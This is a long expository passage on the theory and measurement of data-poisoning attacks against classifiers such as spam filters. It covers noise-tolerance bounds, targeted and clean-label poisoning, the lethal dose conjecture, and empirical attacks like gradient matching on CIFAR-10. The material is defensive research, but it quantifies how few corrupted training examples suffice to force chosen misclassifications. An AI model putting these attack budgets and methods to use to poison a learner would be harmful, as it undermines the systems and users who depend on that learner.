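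Shen made little effort to optimise the constants. The last inequality in the proof, 1/(4k) ≥ 64√η, permits a noise rate η of 2⁻²⁸ even for k = 64 clusters, the most that the theorem allows. For two clusters it permits 2⁻¹⁸, about one in 260,000. The permitted rate falls as 1/k² because more clusters mean thinner pancakes, while the pull of the poison grows with √η.

With these constants, Talwar's older guarantee is better in practice. For 64 clusters, with Shen's pancake density of 1/256, Talwar's condition for the ordinary hinge loss allows a corruption rate of about γ/512, or one message in 5,000 at a margin γ of 0.1. This rate drops below Shen's 2⁻³² only when the margin is smaller than one in eight million. At an error of 1%, Shen's theorem covers margins that small only in about 5 × 10¹⁷ dimensions.

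The required margin is also much larger than its order of magnitude suggests. Shen's theorem requires γ ≥ 16 log(2/ε)/√d, while the standard deviation of a cluster in any direction is at most 1/√d. For an error of 1%, every honest message must be at least 85 standard deviations from the boundary. Few real datasets have such a margin, and on those that do, almost any method would separate the classes if nobody poisoned the data. The clusters must also be equally large. If legitimate invoices are 0.5% of the mail, they are too few to form one of 64 equal clusters.

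These numbers are only what the proofs guarantee. The algorithm may tolerate far more, but the two-rule argument for malicious noise sets an upper limit. Suppose two admissible rules differ on only one of k equal clusters. Their disagreement mass is 1/k, so an attacker with a corruption rate of 1/(k + 1) can make them indistinguishable. Shen's conditions allow such pairs, for example when one cluster lies at a right angle to all the others as seen from the origin. With 64 clusters, no algorithm can guarantee a small error at rates above 1/65, or about 1.5%. With two clusters, the limit is one third. Shen lists a tolerance close to one half as an open goal, but reaching it would take stronger assumptions than these. For 64 clusters, the true tolerance lies between one in 270 million and one in 65, and measured attacks on linear models are a better guide within that range than the theorem.

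*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) extends the method to sparse classifiers, which use only s of the d features. Its algorithm also limits the sum of the absolute weights to √s, and it measures the variance only in directions that satisfy this limit. It needs on the order of s² log⁵ d examples, compared with d log⁴ d for Shen's. For a filter in which 20 of 100,000 words matter, the sample is about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε. Zeng and Shen prove a tolerance of 2⁻²⁸ and say that more careful accounting would give 2⁻⁹/k², which is one in 2,048 for k = 2 clusters and one in two million for k = 64.

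### Why no efficient algorithm does this for every distribution

Every improvement on ε/d relies on an assumption about the data, and there is evidence that such an assumption is necessary. The evidence comes from agnostic learning, a model in which the labels may be arbitrary and the learner has to come close to the error of the best linear rule. If an attacker flips a share η of the labels, the true rule has an error of η on the resulting data, so agnostic learning includes this kind of poisoning.

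Empirical risk minimisation needs only a moderate sample, so the difficulty is computational rather than statistical. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that even if some monomial is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51%, where guessing would get 50%. A monomial is a very simple rule, such as one that flags a message if certain words are present and certain others absent.

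This result doesn't rule out learners that return a nonlinear rule. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, had already shown under a cryptographic assumption that efficient learners of any kind can't always match the best linear rule exactly. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, points out that this still allowed an efficient algorithm with 1.001 times the best error. He shows that, under his assumption, no such algorithm exists. For every efficient learner, there is a distribution on which it does not do noticeably better than guessing, even though some linear rule is wrong on only a tiny constant share of the data. This remains true when the data has a margin, if the margin may shrink polynomially with the number of features.

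Daniely considers large systems of constraints, each of which fixes whether an even or odd number of K chosen variables is true. He assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell a random system from one in which nearly all constraints can hold at once. His proof turns the constraints into training examples. A random system produces labels that are fair coin tosses, which no learner can predict, while a nearly satisfiable one produces labels that a linear rule almost fits. A learner that beat guessing on the second kind could therefore be used to tell the two kinds apart. The hard distribution has yes-or-no features that encode the constraints.

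*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with data that look much more ordinary. The points follow a Gaussian in every direction except one secret direction, along which they lie in thin parallel layers that alternate between spam and legitimate mail. Unless a learner can find that direction, the data look like a Gaussian cloud with random labels, and finding it would solve lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on being hard. No linear rule separates alternating layers, so the construction adds products of the original features as new features until one does. In this larger space, where the linear classifier operates, the data are no longer close to Gaussian.

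The hardness results are about labels, but they also explain the first row of the table. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn linear classifiers with 40% error under 1% malicious noise, on every distribution of yes-or-no features. By the equivalence that Blanc and colleagues proved for distribution-free learning, another efficient algorithm would then have about 41% error under 1% nasty noise. A nasty attacker can flip any 1% of the labels, so this algorithm would beat guessing on Daniely's data, which his assumption rules out. Under that assumption, the rate of malicious noise that an efficient distribution-free algorithm can tolerate at any fixed error clearly below one half must approach zero as the number of features, d, grows. How fast it must do so remains open. The best algorithms that Daniely cites for the agnostic problem stop working when the best linear rule's error exceeds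 about (log d)/d, while his strongest theorem covers only errors that shrink more slowly than any fixed power of 1/d.

The hardness nearly disappears on well-behaved data. For uniform data, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave an algorithm whose error is within ε of the best linear rule's, and which runs in polynomial time for any constant ε. Klivans and Kothari (2014), in *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space*, showed that some difficulty remains even for Gaussian data. If learning certain noisy parity functions is as hard as experts believe, the running time must grow at least like d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), so it can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. This limit applies only to learners that must come within ε of the best rule's error, and Awasthi and colleagues avoid it by accepting a constant multiple of that error.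 A provider with Gaussian data who used an efficient algorithm would therefore increase the error by a constant factor, whereas on Daniely's data the provider would lose the whole advantage over guessing.

### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient algorithms

The equivalence used above holds for learners that work on every distribution, but the algorithms in the lower three rows of the table work only on some. A provider that relies on one of them therefore can't assume that its guarantee holds against an attacker who can also delete messages. Blanc and colleagues' separation for the uniform distribution shows that, in general, such a guarantee may not hold.

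In the construction, each rule contains a secret key. On one part of the inputs, the labels encode the key, with every bit repeated many times. On the rest, a pseudorandom function of the key determines the labels, so no efficient learner can predict them without the key. A malicious attacker can only add contradictory copies of examples. The learner can then see which bits may have been corrupted, and the encoding lets it recover the key even when many bits are missing. A nasty attacker can replace the original examples. Because the encoded key contains few ones, this attacker can turn them all into zeros by changing only a small fraction of the examples. Every key then looks the same to the learner, which can't reach even 51% accuracy.

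Linear classifiers have no hidden key of this sort. Shen reports that efficient algorithms tolerate nasty noise at a rate of order ε on isotropic log-concave data, which matches the rate for malicious noise up to constants. This result came first for Gaussians and later for the whole family. The gap between the two kinds of noise therefore exists for some classes of rules, but not for linear classifiers on these data.

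Blanc and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed distribution, if an algorithm ignores contradictory examples and tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then a modified version tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Ignoring contradictory examples means that the algorithm's output doesn't change if someone adds the same message twice, once marked as spam and once as legitimate. The result holds because a malicious attacker can use two false examples, one to cancel an honest example and one to insert something new, to get the same effect as one replacement by a nasty attacker.

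Support vector machines don't belong to this group. A contradictory pair with score s adds max(0, 1 − s) + max(0, 1 + s) to the hinge loss. This sum is 2 when s is between −1 and 1 and grows with |s| outside that range, so the pair pushes the learner away from rules that give the message a large positive or negative score. In Shen's algorithm the pair also affects the weights. The factor of two therefore doesn't automatically extend the guarantees of Talwar or Shen to nasty noise.

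### Checking the assumptions

All the rates above ε/d depend on conditions that the provider can't take for granted, and a theorem offers no protection if its conditions fail unnoticed. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed testable learning to address this problem. The algorithm receives a sample and either returns a rule or refuses. If it returns a rule, the error must be within the promised bound whatever D is. If D satisfies the assumption, for instance that it is Gaussian, the algorithm must return a rule with high probability. This second requirement rules out an algorithm that always refuses, which would satisfy the first.

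The algorithm only needs to check the properties that the proof of its error bound uses, which are often low-order moments, such as the averages of the squares and fourth powers of the features. It doesn't have to establish that the data are Gaussian, which would take an enormous sample in high dimensions. Non-Gaussian data with nearly the right moments can pass the check, and the error bound still holds for them.

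In the basic framework, the labels may be wrong but the inputs come from D. A malicious attacker also controls some inputs, so the test runs on poisoned data. For example, the fourth power of a standard Gaussian feature averages 3. Among 100,000 messages, one false message with a value of 30 raises this average to about 11, and a strict test would reject otherwise good data. An attacker can use this to stop the provider from ever updating its filter. An attacker can also make unsuitable data pass by adding messages where honest ones are missing.

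A usable test must therefore account for the poison, and Shen's linear program in effect contains one. If no weights satisfy its constraints, either the honest data don't fit the assumed variance, the attacker controls more than the assumed share, or the sample is unusually unlucky. If such weights exist, the bound on the attacker's pull holds whether or not the clusters are log-concave, provided the limit ξ on the number of false examples is correct. The provider can thus check this part of the argument on the poisoned data.

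The margin is harder to check because it concerns only the honest examples and their true labels. The provider might find a linear rule that separates the messages with a wide margin after 1% of them are deleted. But the deleted messages could be honest ones, and deleting a different 1% might leave a different rule with an equally wide margin. The provider cannot tell from the data alone which rule is correct.

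Talwar's theorem allows some honest examples to violate the margin. If a share α of them do, he counts them as outliers, which raises the corruption rate by α and the final error by at most α. An email provider would then only have to know that most of its mail respects the margin. However, the share of violations can't exceed the tolerated corruption rate, and under the constant Shen proves, two honest messages in four billion that violate the margin would be too many.

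If the provider has some messages with trusted labels, it can skip the assumptions and measure the finished filter's error. A filter with an error of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of classifying 300 random messages all correctly, so a perfect result on 300 trusted messages is fairly good evidence that the error is below 1%. The messages must come from the same distribution as future mail, and the attacker must have had no influence on them or their labels. This check can easily miss errors on rare kinds of mail. If invoices are 0.5% of the total, there is a 22% chance that the 300 messages contain none, and a filter that blocks every invoice but makes no other mistakes would then get a perfect result.

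## Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

A spam filter that classifies 300 trusted messages correctly can still misclassify the one message a spammer plans to send tomorrow. The theory of targeted poisoning assumes that the attacker sees the whole training set and the target message, and can then change up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner doesn't know which message is the target. The learner's targeted error is the probability, over a random training set and a random target from D, that some permitted change makes it mislabel the target.

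The targeted error can be much higher than the error of any one poisoned classifier, because the attacker can corrupt the data differently for each target. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and the true boundary is a plane through the centre. As on Gaussian data, relabelling 1% of the examples can tilt the learned boundary by 1.8 degrees, which misclassifies only 1% of inputs. But in 784 dimensions about 62% of inputs lie within 1.8 degrees of the true boundary, and the attacker can tilt the learned boundary towards whichever of them is the target. A learner that fits its training data then has a targeted error of about 62%. Gao and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on such a sphere, a large training set protects the learner only if the corrupted fraction η is small compared with 1/√d, where d is the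 number of features (1/√d is 3.6% for 784 features).

### Vanishing and constant shares of poison

Without any assumption on D, Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for attackers whose share of the data shrinks as the training set grows:

*For every learnable class and every budget that becomes a vanishing share of the training set, there is a learner such that, for every D and every true rule in the class, the targeted error falls towards zero.*

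The simplest such learner trains on a small random subset. If the attacker has changed 100 of a million examples, a random subset of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing a changed one. The subset can grow with the training set while this chance still falls. The method fails if the attacker can predict which examples the learner will draw. Against such an attacker, the learner can divide the million examples into 10,000 groups of 100, train a rule on each group and predict by a vote among the rules. The attacker's 100 changes then affect at most 1% of the rules.

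A spammer with a fixed number of accounts fits this theorem if the provider keeps gaining honest users. One who opens new accounts as fast as honest users do has a constant share η, and for that case Gao and colleagues prove the opposite:

*For every η above zero and every learner whose error on clean data falls to zero for all linear rules, there is a D on which its targeted error approaches 100%.*

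In their construction, the inputs lie on two parallel circles of radius 1, at heights 1 and −1. All messages on the upper circle are spam and all those on the lower circle are legitimate, so the true boundary is the horizontal plane halfway between them. To attack a message on the upper circle, the attacker relabels a short arc around it as legitimate and the opposite arc on the lower circle as spam. With η at 1%, each arc can be 2.4 degrees long. A plane tilted by about 45 degrees cuts off exactly these two arcs, so it fits the whole relabeled dataset. A learner that would find this tilted rule if it were the true one must also find it here, so it misclassifies the target.

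Every message in this example lies 45 degrees from the true boundary, so the clean data have a wide margin, while the tilted rule has almost none. A provider that knew the true rule had a wide margin could reject the tilted rule, but a learner that must work for every linear rule can't.

### The VC dimension times η

The theorem about the two circles doesn't apply to a learner that accepts some error on clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this exception. Its learner also takes a vote, but it fixes the size of each group at about 1/(7η) examples. More data therefore adds voters without making each one more accurate, and the error eventually stops falling even if nobody attacks, but the attacker can never influence much more than a seventh of the voters.

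Hanneke and colleagues prove that the targeted error of the vote is at most six times the clean error of a rule trained on a single group. If fewer than a sixth of the clean voters are wrong on a target, the attacker can corrupt at most another sixth, so more than two thirds still vote correctly. By Markov's inequality, the share of targets on which a sixth or more of the clean voters are wrong is at most six times their average error. This argument works for every D and any method of training the voters.

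Using an older algorithm gives a bound on the targeted error that doesn't depend on D. If the class contains a perfect rule, this algorithm's expected error after training on n clean examples is at most V/(n + 1), where V is the VC dimension. With groups of 1/(7η) examples, the targeted error is then at most 42Vη. For every learner, there is also a D on which the targeted error is at least Vη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The optimal worst-case error is therefore of order Vη, but the proven constants differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

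A linear classifier on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785. At a corruption rate of 0.1%, Vη is 0.785, so the guarantee would be nearly worthless even with a constant of 1. With the proven constant of 42, the bound is 33, which rules nothing out because an error can't exceed 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of this size. For a linear classifier trained on them, the bound is below 1 only if the attacker changes a single image, and even then it allows a targeted error of 55%. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least of the order of its number of weights, so with a million weights, one false example in a million already brings Vη to about 1. If the provider wants a single linear rule instead of a vote, the guarantee is weaker still, because the bound grows with the cube of the number of features.

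The bound in terms of clean error is more useful because it depends on the actual data. At η = 0.1%, the learner would split the 60,000 digits into about 420 groups of 143. If rules trained on 143 real digits had an error of 5%, the targeted error would be at most 30%, whatever the VC dimension. The vote also provides a certificate of stability for each prediction. If 300 voters choose one label and 120 the other, an attacker must change at least 90 training images to produce even a tie. This certificate holds for any data, but a certified prediction can still be wrong.

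### The distribution that makes the bound tight

The hard distribution of Hanneke and colleagues contains V inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them makes up most of the data, and each of the others has probability η/2. In a training set of N examples, a rare input appears about ηN/2 times. The attacker can change ηN examples, which is enough to replace the label on every copy of a rare target input. The labels of the other inputs don't help the learner recover the target's label, because any combination of labels is possible.

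For linear rules on 784 pixels and η = 0.1%, there are 784 rare images, which make up 39% of the data. In a training set of 60,000 images, each rare image appears about 30 times, and the attacker can change 60 images. A learner that trusts the labels gets every rare image wrong, while one that ignores them has to guess and gets half wrong. No learner can therefore guarantee a targeted error below about 20%, even if it knows D, as with the two-point distribution.

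Real digits are much easier to protect than the theorem's hard distribution. Two images of a seven that differ in a few pixels almost always have the same label, so honest labels on similar images are evidence about the target. The learner in the theorem has no such evidence because it can assume only that some linear rule is correct. But part of a real dataset can resemble the hard distribution. For example, an email provider may have 30 invoices from one small supplier among 60,000 messages, with nothing in the other messages to show that the invoices are legitimate. An attacker who relabels those 30 can get the supplier's invoices blocked by corrupting 0.05% of the data.

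### Honest disagreement about labels

The bound of order Vη holds only if some rule in the class is never wrong, but honest users disagree about some mail. If half of them mark a newsletter as spam and half keep it, any filter is wrong about it half the time. In the agnostic setting, which allows for such disagreement, theorists measure the excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the class.

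Disagreement among users makes deterministic learners easy to attack. Suppose users are evenly split on this newsletter, and the learner follows the majority of 10,000 reports. The number of spam reports will usually fall within 100 of 5,000. An attacker who knows how the next user will mark the newsletter can make the majority disagree with that user by changing about 1% of the reports, so the learner is wrong about 95% of the time. Every deterministic learner has to switch its answer at some point as the share of spam reports grows, and Hanneke and colleagues show that near this point its targeted error is at least twice the error of the best rule.

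A randomised learner can avoid the sudden switch. Suppose its probability of answering "spam" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of spam reports rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the reports then moves the probability by only five percentage points. A gentler slope would reduce the attacker's effect further, but the learner would also answer against the majority more often when 55% of users agree. The best compromise spreads the rise over a range of about √η, which gives an excess error of order √η. For classes of VC dimension V, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the best achievable excess error is of order √(Vη), apart from logarithmic factors. The learner that achieves it draws a rule at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's error on the training set.

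For small η, √(Vη) is much worse than Vη. With one newsletter and a corruption rate of 1%, √η is 10%. For the linear classifier on 784 pixels, √(Vη) is 5% when the attacker's share is about three in a million, less than one image in 60,000.

The attacker gains nothing by seeing the learner's random numbers. Suppose the learner draws a number u between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" whenever its probability that the message is spam exceeds u. If the attacker can raise that probability from 50% to 55%, the answer changes only when u is between 0.50 and 0.55, or 5% of the time. This is true even if the attacker knows u, because D was fixed before the learner drew u.

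*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that, when labels are noisy, for every learner there is a fixed D on which a targeted attacker can force an excess error of order √(Vη) at infinitely many training set sizes. Many PAC lower bounds need a different D for each size, but here D stays the same, so collecting more data from it doesn't solve the problem permanently.

### Poison with correct labels

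An attacker who can't get false labels past the provider may still be able to choose which correctly labelled messages the provider receives. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add any number of correctly labelled examples. A learner that fits all its examples remains accurate overall, because it still fits the ones the attacker didn't add, but it can misclassify the message the attacker is targeting.

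Suppose a filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, a rule flags the scores in one interval, and no message is actually spam. If the learner chooses the widest interval without a legitimate example, an attacker can make it flag a target message by adding legitimate messages everywhere except around the target. A learner that chooses the narrowest interval containing all known spam would flag nothing, whatever correct examples the attacker adds. Blum and colleagues prove that this cautious approach works whenever the messages that any two rules both flag are exactly the messages that some rule in the class flags. Filters that require some words and forbid others have this property, if the class also includes a rule that flags nothing. The cautious learner flags a message only when every rule that fits the data flags it, so additional correct examples can only remove mistakes.

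Linear rules don't have this property, and Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can protect them on every D, even with only two features. The construction is easiest to picture in three dimensions, with all inputs on the surface of a ball and the true boundary plane cutting that surface in a circle. The honest messages all lie on this circle, and the true rule labels them spam. To attack a message at a point v on the circle, the attacker adds legitimate messages from a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at v. Their labels are correct because every point of the second circle except v lies on the legitimate side of the plane.

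The training data now form a circle of spam and a circle of legitimate mail that meet at the target v. The legitimate circle could equally well be the honest data, in which case the true rule makes everything on it legitimate, including v, and the attacker added the spam. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner is wrong about v half the time on average. The attacker must add as many examples as there are honest ones, so η is 50% of the total.

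Few real datasets lie exactly on a boundary, and a learner that could rely on a gap at the boundary would be safe from this attack. The curvature is more realistic, because many systems scale their inputs to length 1, which puts them on a sphere. No point on a sphere lies between other points on it, so a plane can separate any one of them from the rest.

If D has a margin, linear rules can be protected, but the number of examples needed may be enormous. Suppose the inputs lie within distance 1 of the centre and honest examples of opposite classes are at least γ apart. The learner of Blum and colleagues covers the space with balls so small that none contains honest examples of both classes, then labels each ball by an example inside it. With d features, this takes up to (2/γ)ᵈ balls. For three features and γ = 0.5, there are 64 balls, and the theorem guarantees a targeted error of 1% at 99%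 confidence with about 56,000 examples. For 784 features and the same γ, there are about 10⁴⁷² balls.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable. At γ = 1/8 and for more than 256 features, Blum and colleagues show that for every learner there is a D on which a targeted error of ε takes more than

e^((d − 1)/128) / (192ε)

examples. For ε = 1% and 784 features, this is only 236 examples, which any image dataset exceeds. For the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image it is 14 billion. The theorem therefore says little about handwritten digits, while the same formula gives an impossible requirement for small photographs.

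On this hard D, a single legitimate message makes up most of the mail, and a small share of spam is spread evenly over half of a high-dimensional sphere. Random points on such a sphere are nearly at right angles to each other, so a new spam message has no close neighbours in the training set. The attacker adds a mirror image of the training data, and the learner can't distinguish the original from the copy. Against a support vector machine, the attacker needs to add only one legitimate message, placed just across the boundary from the target and closer to it than any known spam. With 3,072 features, it takes about 3.4 billion examples to reduce the share of messages open to this attack to 1%.

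Photographs are spread unevenly across the 3,072 dimensions. Adjacent pixels have similar colours, and most pictures of a common object resemble other pictures of it, so typical targets have the close neighbours that the hard distribution lacks. An unusual photograph may have no close neighbours, and the construction describes such a target reasonably well.

If the attacker can add only t correctly labelled examples, the number of training examples needed is no longer exponential. About Vt/ε are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. The error is then about V times the attacker's share of the training data. This is the same order as when the attacker may use false labels, so checking every label helps the provider little in the worst case.

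### The lethal dose conjecture

Worst-case bounds use the VC dimension to measure how much data a learner needs, although a learner needs far less data for some inputs than for others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, instead use the amount of data needed for the prediction in question. They conjecture that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, it can tolerate about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

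A learner should be able to tolerate this many corruptions by voting. The training set contains N/n groups that are each large enough to give the right answer, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of them to change the majority. The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues on the clean error of a single group proves a version of this for errors averaged over all inputs. The rough argument that a learner cannot tolerate many more is that if a random sample needs n examples to settle the label, useful evidence appears only about once in n examples. The whole training set then contains about N/n pieces of evidence, and an attacker who can remove or contradict that many leaves the learner without an answer.

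The number n depends on D and on the input. If 10,000 of 100,000 training messages are copies of one advertisement, a random sample of about 10 messages is likely to include a copy, so the conjecture gives a tolerance of the order of 10,000 poisoned examples. If only 20 messages come from a small supplier, a sample needs about 5,000 messages to include one, and the tolerance is about 20. The filter and its VC dimension are the same in both cases. On the hard distribution of Hanneke and colleagues, a sample needs about 2/η examples to include most of the rare inputs, so the conjecture gives a tolerance of the order of the attacker's budget, as it should.

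Suya and colleagues, who studied linear models in 2023, object that the conjecture can overstate what an attacker can do by only adding data. An attacker with access to the stored data can delete all 20 of the supplier's invoices, after which a learner may have no evidence about the next one. A spammer who can only add messages has to outweigh the 20 that remain. If the provider also checks labels, the spammer can't contradict those 20, and a learner that stores its labels for this supplier's mail is safe however many messages the spammer adds. For such an attacker, N/n is a cautious estimate of the tolerance.

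### Differences between targets on real images

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the success of targeted attacks varies from one target image to another. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker knows the training set and the network's architecture, and alters 500 of the images (1%) too slightly for people to notice, leaving their labels unchanged. An attack succeeds only if a network trained on the altered data puts the target in the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Their main method, gradient matching, alters the images so that training on them changes the network in much the same way as training on the target with the wrong label.

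They attacked 100 test images of planes, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes and training eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few attacks had a rate close to that. Of the 900 attacks, 58.7% succeeded all eight times, while 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a spammer can deliver one particular message. A spammer willing to send any of a hundred messages can choose the easiest and will almost certainly succeed.

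Xu and colleagues tried to predict which targets are easy to poison without attacking them. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly during training. For each class, they attacked the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, in 72,000 runs in total. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.8% on the low-scoring ones. This agrees with the direction of the lethal dose conjecture, if the images that networks learn early and reliably are also the ones they need few examples to learn.

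Poisoning may not explain all of this gap. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean network already predicted the class the attacker wanted, and such cases are likely to be more common among low-scoring images. A second experiment avoids this problem by attacking only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Xu and colleagues took a network trained on other images and retrained only its last layer. An attack called bullseye polytope still succeeded on 94.7% of the low-scoring images and 49.8% of the high-scoring ones.

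Difficult targets required many more altered images for a similar success rate. In a test with ten low-scoring and ten high-scoring images, gradient matching succeeded 70.0% of the time on the low-scoring images with 0.1% of the training set altered (50 images), and 72.5% of the time on the high-scoring images with 5% altered (2,500 images). The corruption rate reported as sufficient for the attack can therefore differ by a factor of 50 on the same dataset and network, depending on which targets the experimenters chose.

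Xu and colleagues use "worst-case evaluation" to mean evaluation on the targets where the attacker does worst, whereas the worst case in the theorems is the distribution D on which the learner does worst. Success on the targets that are hardest to attack is a good test of an attack, but a provider that wants to know its own risk should look at the easiest ones. The targeted error in the theorems is an average over D, so it can be low even when a rare kind of mail, such as invoices, is unprotected.

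The score predicts attack success much better at its extremes than in between. For 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.51. In one test on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the expected order was reversed, and gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against high-scoring images and 25.0% against low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the classes well enough for the score to be informative. A provider could use the score to choose which predictions to check first, but a high score is weak evidence that a prediction is safe, especially when the model has few examples of each class.

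## Poisoning attacks that work on almost any distribution

In the impossibility proofs for targeted poisoning, the theorist picks a distribution D that suits the attack. The p-tampering attacks of Mahloujifar and colleagues, and the stronger attacks that followed, instead work on any D on which the learner sometimes fails without poisoning. Failure can mean any outcome the attacker wants, such as a filter misclassifying one chosen message or having an overall error above 1%. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) note that a negative result is stronger when it concerns one given distribution.

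### Tampering with a random share of the data

p-tampering is malicious noise without false labels, and its p is the corruption rate η. Training examples arrive one at a time, and the attacker knows the earlier ones and, in the targeted version, the target, but not the ones still to come. Each replacement must be an example that D could have produced. In their 2017 paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks "defensible", because the attacker can always claim that the examples arose honestly.

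Suppose a deterministic learner, one that always produces the same filter from the same training set, misclassifies the target on a share δ₀ of clean training sets. The attacker can then raise this probability to almost

δ₀ / (1 − η(1 − δ₀)).

For δ₀ = 1%, this is 1.01% at η = 1% and only 1.98% at η = 50%. A weaker attacker, who can only discard an example and let a fresh honest one take its place, reaches about 1.49% at η = 50%.

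These are minimum gains, and for some kinds of failure the attacker can't do much better. Suppose a filter blocks a small supplier's invoice only if its training set contains no invoices from that supplier, and training sets contain 4.6 such invoices on average. About 1% of clean training sets then contain none. At η = 1%, the attacker has only a 1% chance of being able to remove each invoice, which raises the chance of failure from 1% to 1.05%. An attacker who could choose which messages to replace would remove all the supplier's invoices, which in 99% of training sets means replacing at most ten messages.

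The same difference appears when the attacker wants to raise the overall error. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that p-tampering doesn't prevent PAC learning at any η below 100% if some rule in the class is always right. A learner that fits all its data also fits the untouched examples, which are still a random sample from D, just as they are when an attacker only adds correctly labelled examples.

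This protection can fail if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it. For η = 1%, the counterexample has 200 equally common inputs, which the true rule may label in any way. The attacker replaces every copy of one input, or 0.5% of the data, with copies of another, so the learner has to guess the missing input's label. The possible error is only 0.5%, but more data doesn't reduce it. This proof again relies on a chosen data distribution D.

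### The distance to a training set that fails

For a chosen target, an attacker who selects the examples can do far more than a p-tampering attacker, and on any D. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, let the attacker see the whole training set before changing it. The attacker also knows the learner, the true rule and the target, but still has to use correct labels. Their theorem has this form:

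*For every D, every true rule and every deterministic learner that fails on clean data with probability δ₀, there is an attacker who makes it fail with probability at least 1 − δ₁ by replacing at most √(m · ln(1/(δ₀δ₁))) of the m training examples.*

The proof treats a training set as a single point with m coordinates, one for each labelled message. The distance between two training sets is the number of positions in which they differ. Since the messages are independent, the points follow a product distribution. Under such a distribution, if a set of points isn't extremely improbable, nearly every point is close to it. This is called concentration of measure. The proof applies it to the set of training sets on which the learner fails. The number of dimensions is the number of training examples, not features, so the theorem needs no assumption about the shape of D.

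A short calculation gives the distance. For a random clean training set, let f be the smallest number of examples that the attacker must replace to reach a failing one. Replacing one example changes f by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality states that such a function falls short of its average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2t²/m), and the same limit applies to exceeding the average by t. If a is the average of f, then f falls short of it by a whenever the clean training set already fails, which has probability δ₀. Therefore δ₀ ≤ e^(−2a²/m), which means that a is at most √(m/2) · √ln(1/δ₀). Using the inequality again for values above the average shows that

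√(m/2) · (√ln(1/δ₀) + √ln(1/δ₁))

replacements are enough, except with probability δ₁.

For a million training messages and δ₀ = δ₁ = 1%, this is 707 × (2.146 + 2.146), or about 3,035 messages. By replacing 0.3% of the data, the attacker raises the failure rate from 1% to 99%. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which rests on a related inequality by Talagrand, gives the same number here, but a slightly larger one than McDiarmid's inequality when δ₀ and δ₁ differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues also show that if the limit applies only to the average number of replacements, an average of about 1,517 is enough to make the learner fail every time.

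An example shows why the budget grows with the square root of m. Suppose half of all messages contain a certain word, and the filter blocks the target if more than 501,163 of its million training messages contain it. The count has a standard deviation of 500, which is half the square root of m, so the filter blocks the target on about 1% of clean training sets. A typical training set is 1,163 messages short of the threshold, and the attacker can close that gap by replacing messages that lack the word with correctly labelled ones that contain it. With 2,326 replacements, the filter blocks the target on 99% of training sets. The general bound, which holds for every deterministic learner, is 3,035, only 30% higher. But ten replacements were enough for the small supplier's invoices, so the bound can greatly overstate what an attacker needs.

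At a fixed δ₀, the attacker must replace a smaller share of the data as the training set grows. With δ₀ = δ₁ = 1%, the attacker must replace 3% of 10,000 messages but only 0.03% of 100 million. However, δ₀ usually falls as the learner gets more data.

### The probability of failure on clean data

The distribution affects the bound only through δ₀. For a million training messages and a 99% chance of success, the bound from McDiarmid's inequality is as follows:

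| Failure probability on clean data, δ₀ | Sufficient replacements | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,035 | 0.3% |
| one in a billion | 4,736 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 12,247 | 1.2% |
| e^(−10,000) | 72,228 | 7.2% |

Failures that a provider would never see in practice are still within easy reach of the attacker. The bound only becomes large when δ₀ is exponentially small in the number of examples. If δ₀ = e^(−cm), the average distance to a failing training set can be as large as √(c/2) · m, which is a constant share of the data. For c = 0.01 the share is about 7%. (The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives 7% as an average and 10% as a fixed limit.)

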